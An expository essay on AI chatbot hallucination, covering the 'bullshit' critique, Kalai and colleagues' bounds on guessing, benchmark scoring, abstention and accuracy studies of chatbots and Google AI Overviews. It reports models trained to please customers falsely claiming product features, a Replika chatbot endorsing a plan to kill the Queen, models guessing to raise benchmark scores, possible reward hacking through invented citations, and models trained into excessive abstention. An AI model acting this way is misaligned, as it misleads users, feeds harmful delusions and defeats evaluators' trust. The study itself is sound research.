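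Hallucination in the chatbot sense refers only to the output, not to the speaker's state of mind. This makes it easier to identify, since nobody has to decide what a language model believes or intends. But calling an output a hallucination doesn't explain its cause, because a misread document, a faulty calculation and a made-up reference can all end in one. Zhang and colleagues don't count an answer as a hallucination if it is merely ambiguous, incomplete, biased or evasive, such as "The capital of a European country" when someone asks what the capital of France is.

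### The argument that chatbots produce bullshit

Some philosophers think that the word should say something about the cause. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and sometimes fails. They prefer Frankfurt's term. Their argument has two premises:

1. Bullshit is any utterance produced with indifference to whether it is true.
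2. A language model produces its output without regard to truth, because its designers built it to continue text convincingly.
3. Therefore its output is bullshit.

The conclusion also applies to correct answers. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit "need not be false", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Bullshit differs from honest speech in how it comes about.

The first premise departs somewhat from Frankfurt, who also thought that bullshitters hide their aims. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit with that intention "hard" and bullshit without it "soft", and they are confident only that chatbots produce the soft kind. Fisher (2024) doubts that a mindless machine can even be indifferent. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" aren't indifferent to the person they seem to greet, because they aren't saying anything. Fisher repairs the argument by defining "mindless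 bullshitting" as answering a factual question without first assessing the answer for truth, a definition that doesn't depend on whether models have minds.

The second premise is much more doubtful. It describes pretraining well, but in mathematics and programming developers also reward models for correct outputs. There is also some evidence that models carry information about what is true and that their claims partly depend on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured this with a "Bullshit Index":

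BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement of being true and whether it asserts (1) or denies (0) the statement. Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.1. If it asserts the likely pair and denies the unlikely pair, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one from each pair, r is 0 and the index is 1, which means complete indifference to the truth. If it denies the likely pair and asserts the unlikely pair, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because lying consistently still depends on which statements the model considers likely to be true.

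Liang and colleagues tested small open models as assistants in a simulated shop, where the assistant could see product records that the customer couldn't. When the record showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed 12% of the time that the product had it. After further training to satisfy customers, it did so 68% of the time. Where the record left the feature blank, the figure rose from 21% to 84.5%. The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. They conclude that the models' claims depended less on the truth after training, although the models hadn't become much more confused about it.

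These results support Hicks and colleagues' worry about products that companies train to please, but they count against the general premise that disregard for truth is built into language models. If it were, there would have been little connection for the extra training to weaken. The evidence is limited because the models were small and are now old, and because Liang and colleagues estimated "internal belief" from the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A sceptic could say that they only compared one kind of output with another.

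Hicks and colleagues could also reply that a human bullshitter is often right, since a convincing story usually contains some truth. On their view, a model that gives true answers because they earned rewards still tracks truth only incidentally.

This reply relies on an ambiguity. "Without regard to truth" can mean that the producer doesn't care about truth, or that the output doesn't depend on it. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but nobody would call its reading bullshit, because the reading depends on the temperature. If the phrase means not caring, the second premise may be true of every language model, but it is equally true of thermometers. If it means not depending on truth, the premise is true to different degrees for different models and topics, and it fits a model's guess about a small museum's closing day far better than its answer to an arithmetic problem.

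Hicks and colleagues might answer that a thermometer's function is to be accurate, whereas a chatbot's is to sound human. The dispute then depends on what gives an artefact its function. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, distinguishes several philosophical accounts of function and argues that the bullshit critique has implausible implications. If a product's function includes whatever its developers select for, then accuracy is part of the function of models rewarded for correct answers, at least in subjects where developers can test it.

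Fisher argues instead that chatbots can stop bullshitting if they check their answers. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, an event that Fisher had no reason to think had happened. ChatGPT produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. A month later, it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record, although other users could still get false accounts. In Fisher's view, a system that checks its answer against an outside source, or passes on what it has retrieved, isn't bullshitting even if the source is poor. The chatbot that repeated the outdated travel guide would therefore be wrong, but it wouldn't be bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues object that a model may send a database the wrong query or misinterpret the result. Fisher's view is more convincing for a system that copies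 the relevant passage than for one that predicts a paraphrase token by token.

### Hallucinating with a chatbot

On all of these accounts, a chatbot produces a falsehood and a person receives it. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that people can also hallucinate "with" a chatbot, when the two build a false belief together. Osler draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend into tools and other people. In an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man with Alzheimer's disease called Otto keeps addresses in a notebook and uses it as other people use their memory. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's memory.

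In one form of hallucinating with AI, the chatbot introduces the error. In Osler's example, Otto relies on a chatbot that stores his past conversations. The chatbot lists a non-existent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among his favourite places, and Otto goes looking for a museum he seems to remember. For Osler, the hallucination is the distorted process of remembering, which involves both Otto and the chatbot.

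In the other form, the person introduces the error and the chatbot reinforces it. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika. He claimed to be an assassin of the Sith, the villains of the *Star Wars* films. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and agreed that he was well trained. On Christmas Day, Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and police arrested him. A later assessment found that he had psychosis. Osler argues that the chatbot's approval made a private fantasy feel like a shared reality, whereas a human friend might have asked questions or shown alarm.

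Chail's case shows a gap in tests that score factuality claim by claim. The chatbot's reply "That's very wise" is a value judgment, and when Chail asked whether it still loved an assassin, it answered "Absolutely I do". A fact-checker would find few false claims about the world in such replies, yet they may have strengthened a dangerous false belief.

"Delusion" is a better word for what happened to Chail, because a delusion is a false belief and a hallucination is a false perception. Osler accepts that readers may prefer "delusion". One can also describe both examples without the theory, by saying that a chatbot misled Otto and another encouraged Chail. The descriptions with and without the theory predict the same events, so the examples can't show which is right. A single case also can't show how much the chatbot contributed, since Chail might have acted without it.

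### What depends on the choice of word

Researchers don't need the word "hallucination" to investigate whether an answer is true, whether its source supports it, whether the user believes it, and what the user then does. If an AI system gives the wrong closing day for a museum, the same visitors will arrive when it is closed whether the error is called a "hallucination" or "bullshit".

The choice of word affects what people expect and how they respond. Hicks and colleagues fear that "hallucination" leads developers to correct a model's inputs when the problem is how it produces text. Routledge presents evidence that calling AI outputs "bullshit" undermines efforts in education to reduce harm from the technology. Surveys or experiments could test both of these claims about human behaviour.

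How common hallucination is, and whether it can be eliminated, also depend on the definition. Cossio reports a proof that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. In that proof, a model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, its output differs from the single correct answer to at least one question. The proof shows that, for any model, one can construct a set of questions and correct answers on which it fails this test. But "I don't know" also differs from the correct answer, so a model that abstained whenever it was unsure would still count as hallucinating, even if it never stated a falsehood.

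## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In May 2025, researchers asked the DeepSeek-V3 model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such answers to two causes. Pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains none, and later training fails to remove them because most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". *Nature* published a later version in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, according to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*.

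### Producing true statements and recognising them

The argument about pretraining compares producing a valid statement with deciding whether a given statement is valid. A language model can produce statements, and it also assigns every statement a probability, so it can be used as a classifier that treats statements with high probabilities as valid. If this classifier can't separate true statements from false ones, a model that imitates its training text will produce some of the false ones.

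Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- err is the probability that a statement sampled from the pretrained model is an error.
- err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the classifier's error rate on a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
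- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

The proof bounds the model's errors in two parts, those the classifier accepts and those it rejects. Let q be the share of errors that the classifier wrongly accepts. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces them with a total probability of at least q. Let r be the share of the training distribution that the classifier wrongly rejects. The model's total probability on rejected statements must be within δ of r. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives err ≥ q + r − |V|/|E| − δ. The classifier's error rate on the test, err_iiv, is the average of q and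 r, so q + r equals 2·err_iiv.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. For 100 people and 365 possible dates, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. A model with no information about the birthdays gives each of the 36,500 statements the same probability, which is just below the cut-off of 1/36,400. The classifier therefore rejects every statement and is wrong about the true ones, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

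Suppose the model now learns 80 of the birthdays and guesses each date with equal probability for the other 20 people. If everyone comes up equally often, err_iiv falls to 0.1 and the bound falls to 19.7%. The model's error rate is 19.9%.

A model that replied "I don't know" about those 20 people would make no errors. The bound permits this because the model would put a fifth of its probability on replies that never occur in the training text, which would raise δ to 0.2. But Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss when one scales the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model whose training has settled at a minimum should have a δ close to zero. The training objective therefore favours guessing a date over replying "I don't know" wherever the text always names a date.

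### Facts that appear only once

Some birthdays, such as Einstein's, appear in many documents, and others only in a single obituary. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate, from the share that appear once, how likely the next mention is to concern somebody new. If a text has 1,000 mentions of birthdays and 200 concern people who come up only once, that probability is about 200/1,000, or 20%. The model may well have memorised those 200 birthdays, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

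For arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern helps to predict, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question appears with an answer only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The correction terms lower this floor noticeably when the training set is small. For a calibrated model, the floor is 7.7% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. The theorem does not account for error rates far above sr, because a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate is barely above it.

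The bound is not useful for questions with few possible answers. A museum's closing day has only six wrong answers, so the second term alone lowers the bound by 33 percentage points. A model that picked one of the seven days at random would still get the day wrong for six in seven of the museums it had never read about.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each word from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied how many facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The slope is below one because miscalibration also rose, which reduces the lower bound on the rate of false statements. When they deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little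 as 5% of the training examples, false statements fell by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The experiment supports the theory in a setting that was built to match its assumptions and differs from a commercial chatbot. The listed reviewers were "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, apparently Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who first proved the bound.

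Models also make errors when they aren't missing any facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contains all the information needed to answer it. The model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and found one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's mistake to a poor model. In *Paper close reading*, a commentary on their paper's abstract and introduction, a critic describes a similar case, in which a chatbot loses a minus sign while solving an equation. Many people would call the result a hallucination, though it has little to do with uncertainty.

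### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain where pretraining taught it to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Answering therefore raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, even 1 in 365.

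A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a wrong answer cost L points, and let the model be right with probability p. Answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only if

p > L/(1 + L) = t

In the earlier example, a model gave a probability of 0.6 to "Monday" as the museum's closing day. The last column shows the model's expected score for answering "Monday".

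| Penalty L | Answer only if confidence exceeds t | Expected score for "Monday" at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With a penalty of 1, the model would still answer, and it would be wrong, because the museum closes on Tuesdays. A penalty can only prevent errors when the model is unsure of its answer. Small penalties may have very little effect. Until 2016, the American SAT exam deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That set the threshold for answering at 20% confidence, the same as the odds of a blind guess, so a student who could rule out a single option did better by guessing.

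Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older benchmarks also give it no credit. One of them is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

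SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions that Haas and colleagues later revised, does separate the outcomes. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it with three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it to compare two of the company's models:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
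| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks above the newer one on accuracy. Per hundred questions, it attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0.

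### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions in mainstream benchmarks. Each question would state the required confidence t, the penalty t/(1 − t) for a mistake, and the zero score for "I don't know". (For t = 0.75 the preprint gives the penalty as 2, a misprint for 3.) The *Nature* version calls this an open rubric. If the rule is hidden, which model scores best depends on the penalty, with higher penalties favoring more cautious models. If the rule is stated, a single model can do well at any penalty by adjusting how often it answers.

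*Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the guide to the study's code, describes how the researchers tested this. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of the time. With a closed rubric, they gave the models only the question and rescored the same answers under penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With an open rubric, they also gave the models the scoring rule, so the models could answer differently under each penalty. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the whole experiment cost $2,779.

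The closed-rubric answers are fixed, so any difference in behaviour between the two conditions comes from stating the rule. A model that followed the rule perfectly would abstain more as the penalty rose. Of the answers it still gave, fewer than 50% would be wrong under a penalty of 1, fewer than 25% under a penalty of 3, and fewer than 10% under a penalty of 9. Georgia Tech presents open rubrics as an easy way for developers to reduce hallucinations.

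Other tests suggest that the effect of such instructions varies a lot between models. The critic in *Paper close reading* asked a later DeepSeek model the birthday question, and it again made up dates. When the critic explicitly gave it the option of saying it didn't know, it did so. By contrast, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found that open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it. Naboulsi also cites an experiment on science problems in which more elaborate prompts raised the abstention rate of leading 2026 models from 0% to 27.3%.

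The *Nature* experiment also included a self-consistency check, which doesn't depend on the model following a rule. The researchers sampled two answers to each question and replaced both with "I don't know" if they differed. This works well for pure guesses, because a model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates will give the same date twice in only about one of every 365 pairs. DeepSeek's three different birthdays would have failed the check.

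Answering only when two independent samples agree works less well when the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability. If the correct answer is Tuesday, and the model assigns 0.6 to Monday, 0.3 to Tuesday and 0.1 to Sunday, two samples agree on Monday 36% of the time, on Tuesday 9% and on Sunday 1%. Wrong answers fall from 70% to 37%, but correct ones fall from 30% to 9%, so the correct share of the answers still given drops from 30% to 20%.

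### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem about pretraining assumes that the training text contains no errors. Any real collection contains some, and models copy them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the bound. The theorem also shows that cleaning the data wouldn't be enough to stop models from making errors.

Treating facts as arbitrary is more of a problem. Birthdays are close to random, but most museums close on Mondays, so a model can do better than chance on museums it has never read about. For facts that follow such patterns, the share that appear only once in the training data probably overstates how often the model is wrong.

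The calibration assumption fits only pretrained models. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. When the calibration error δ can be large, the theorem no longer guarantees a minimum error rate. It therefore explains how false answers first arise, but can't predict how often a finished chatbot will give them.

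When a search finds a fact and the model copies it correctly, the floor on errors no longer applies, because the answer doesn't have to come from the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but their point about scoring still applies when the search finds nothing, because a guess still scores higher than an admission of failure. Search also doesn't help a model count letters.

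### Does test scoring shape training?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that how researchers score models affects how the models behave. OpenAI itself says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers compete on leaderboards, so they train and select models that score well on them.

Experiments confirm that this kind of scoring has the predicted effect when it is used as a training reward. *KARL* (2026) trained a model on factual questions, giving it one point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise. The model became more accurate, but it stopped abstaining altogether and gave many false answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger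 models.

It is less clear whether the same pressure explains the behaviour of commercial chatbots. The critic in *Paper close reading* asks why leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their benchmark scores keep climbing. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, for example, both abstained when asked for Kalai's birthday. The comparison of OpenAI's two models raises the same difficulty, because the company released the newer one even though it was slightly less accurate and abstained far more. Developers evidently also respond to other things, such as user complaints. OpenAI argues that a good hallucination test would not be enough, because one such test has little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. That is plausible, but neither the preprint nor the company's post measures the effect.

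The critic also suggests a different cause: the people or programs that grade answers during training may not notice a plausible falsehood. A penalty is then less effective. If the grader passes a share u of false answers, guessing pays whenever

p > (t − u)/(1 − u)

With a penalty of 3 and a grader that misses 30% of errors, the confidence above which a model scores better by guessing than by abstaining falls from 75% to 64%. If the grader misses 75% or more, guessing always has the better expected score, even when the question states the penalty. Better graders would reduce this incentive to guess, which open rubrics alone would not do.

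Naboulsi tried to separate what models can't do from what training rewards, which Kalai and colleagues don't do empirically. Naboulsi asked twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it, and asking for sources made post-trained models invent far more citations. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer based only on surface features of citations. It rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more.

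These results are what one would expect if training rewarded the appearance of support. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that fabrication would increase most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. Post-trained models may instead be more likely to comply when a user asks for sources. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible but unproven cause, since nobody varied it during training. *KARL* did vary the reward, but on short factual questions rather than citations. Scoring therefore probably contributes to guessing, but it is still unclear how much of the guessing in commercial products it explains.

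### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) gives a proof, summarised by Cossio, that uses a technique called diagonalisation to show that every model must hallucinate. The proof lists every version of every model as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s reply, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s reply, and so on down the list. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong on the resulting answer key. Cossio adds that for any single model one can construct a key on which it fails infinitely often, and that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by its own reasoning.

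The proof is sound, but it relies on an answer key built to defeat the models, so it doesn't show that they must fail on questions about birthdays or closing days. Even infinitely many failures may hardly matter if they fall on questions that almost nobody asks, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that their probability can be made negligible. The same paper points out that another well-known proof, based on the fact that no method can predict whether every program will halt, is also essentially diagonal. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a different kind of theorem, in which the obstacle is how models compute their answers rather than the difficulty of checking them.

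Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a program that answers questions using only a fixed database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Those abstentions would count as failures in the diagonal proof, so the disagreement is mostly about how to define hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' definition is closer to what users care about, because an abstention doesn't give anyone a false belief.

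Vempala nevertheless told Georgia Tech that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". This is consistent with the preprint if it refers to pretrained models, which can't both match their training text and avoid errors. A finished chatbot can stop matching that text in order to avoid errors, but it may then produce a narrower range of valid statements. Kalai and colleagues cite two theoretical studies in which any model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full variety of valid ones.

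### What abstention costs

The database and calculator would make a poor chatbot, and a strict confidence threshold makes any chatbot less useful. If a model is well calibrated and 60% confident on each of 100 questions, it should decline all of them under a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer. This prevents 40 false answers but also withholds 60 true ones. That is worthwhile if the questions are about drug doses, but not if the user can check each answer in a few seconds.

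Training for abstention can also make models abstain too often. When *KARL* replaced its simple reward with a fixed scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, models began early in training to abstain excessively, and they never recovered. A model that is usually wrong at the start gets a higher reward by abstaining, and once it abstains on every question, it no longer discovers which ones it could have answered.

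Abstaining at the right time doesn't necessarily require a large model. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of the language can simply abstain, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for an error would depend on the harm it does, which varies with the user and the task. They also concede that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out much of what a careful speaker does. A chatbot that is unsure of a birthday can say "sometime in autumn". One that is unsure of a museum's hours can say that most museums close on Mondays but that it couldn't confirm the hours of this one. Both replies give more information than a refusal, but a test that accepts only an exact date or day would mark them wrong.

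## How often the answers are wrong

In tests from late 2025 and 2026, between a few per cent and 90% of chatbot answers failed. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the testers asked and what they counted as a failure, so a failure rate means little without a description of the test.

### Answering without search

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of what models can recall without looking anything up. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and reworded or removed ambiguous ones. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard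 enough.

One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A separate model grades "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply such as "I'm not certain" as not attempted. The model being tested is instructed to answer only if it is confident.

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions. The test reports three measures:

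accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrongly. It abstained or was partly right on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, should be about 57% (12 of 21). Because both published figures are rounded, the exact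 rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

The same calculation works for an older model whose hallucination rate is known. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in November 2025, had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8. These figures imply that 31% of its answers were wrong and that its hallucination rate was 49%, close to the published rate of 48%.

Fable 5.2, the best model, gave a wrong answer to about one question in eight, so a headline saying that it "hallucinates 57% of the time" would be badly misleading. The 57% covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. It still shows a real weakness, because on those questions the model gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained or gave a partly correct one.

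Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but they gave fewer correct answers. The third-highest net score in the ranking was 64, and neither Gemini model can have scored more than that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy can therefore be at most about 65%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that has Gemini's hallucination rate and an accuracy of 60%, and with a program that never answers.

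| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | about 57% |
| Imaginary cautious model | 60 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 58 | 4% |
| Program that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Which of the first two models is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If each wrong answer lost two points instead of one, the cautious model would lead by 57 to 55. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis converts these results into up to ten points for accuracy and up to five for a low hallucination rate. The cautious model would also lead under that rule, with 10.8 points to about 10.0 for Fable 5.2.

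A model can have a low hallucination rate without containing much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the lowest rate after the Gemini models, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the net score has a similar weakness, since a program that never answered would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested.

Scores were low in late 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at the benchmark's launch that all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right (its hallucination rate), or about 49% of all the questions. In just over a year, the best net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) rose from 4.8 to 67, and the leading model's share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 12%.

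The leading model's hallucination rate didn't fall over the same period. Models made fewer errors mainly because they could answer more questions correctly, and the leading model, at least, was no better at declining to answer when it couldn't.

The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the test changed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis cut it to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new questions and repaired faulty ones. It also changed the grading model. The revision lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two sets. There is also little sign that models did well by memorising published questions, since average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the new public and private questions.

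### Answers from a search engine

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, draw on web pages to answer questions. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi tested them by entering the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA as Google searches. It ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced the Gemini 2 model behind the summaries with Gemini 3. The newspaper's article, republished by The Star as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of the answers were accurate in October and 91% in February.

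Some errors came from poor sources. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages it cited, a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was vague, and a Wikipedia article gave both years. In other cases the search found the right source, but the model still gave a wrong answer. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an overview said there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him.

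Oumi also checked whether the answers were grounded, meaning that the cited sources supported them. Webb (2026) describes the procedure in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi's software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited passages. GPT-5 checked the answer against SimpleQA's key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the cited passages. The software excluded a search if no overview appeared after several attempts, or if it couldn't find the exact passages. This left 1,609 searches for Gemini 3, a little over a third of the total.

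Of those 1,609 overviews, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the passages they cited. Another 52% were right but contained at least one claim that those passages didn't support.

Grounding seems to have worsened as accuracy improved. The newspaper reported that 37% of correct answers were ungrounded in October and 56% in February. Webb gives the same percentages for 158 searches that Oumi could assess in both rounds, but as shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be 42% and 60%. On those searches, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a gain of about eight answers, while the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, a loss of about 22. This small set therefore gives stronger evidence for the decline in grounding than for the gain in accuracy.

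An ungrounded claim may still be true. Webb concedes that Oumi couldn't see everything Google's system gave the model, which may have relied on other parts of a page or on sources it didn't cite. But a reader can't confirm an ungrounded answer by following the links. When measuring accuracy, Oumi checked only the answer to the question asked. An overview with the right year for a museum's opening but the wrong architect would count as accurate, so the share of overviews with at least one false claim was probably above 9% on these questions.

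AI models did nearly all the judging, and they make mistakes too. Oumi's staff checked a small sample by hand and, on 25 accurate overviews, found no false positives from HallOumi and about 3% false negatives. This makes large errors in the grounding results less likely, but the sample is too small to rule out an error of several percentage points.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, the corrected version by Haas and colleagues. Webb replies that a Gemini model's scores on the two tests differ by only about three points. If faulty answer keys accounted for three points of the 9% error rate, 6% of the answers would still be wrong.

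The complaint about what people search for is harder to answer. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that at least one model had failed, and meant them to test models without internet access. Such questions should produce more errors than ordinary ones. Measuring how many more would require a random sample of real searches, which Oumi, unlike Google, doesn't have.

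The test may understate how often answers are wrong because it uses settled facts, such as the date a museum opened, that few people have a motive to falsify. People may have a motive to publish false claims that promote themselves or a product. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot dog eating contest that never took place. A day later, Google's answer listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. The test doesn't measure how often this kind of manipulation works.

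### News and voting

Answers about current events are usually longer, and the facts in them change. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a large test of such answers, led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025). Their criteria included accuracy, sourcing, context and whether an answer kept opinion separate from fact (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

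The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. At least 25% of the answers therefore had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem.

Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall rate of 45% therefore depends partly on which products the EBU included.

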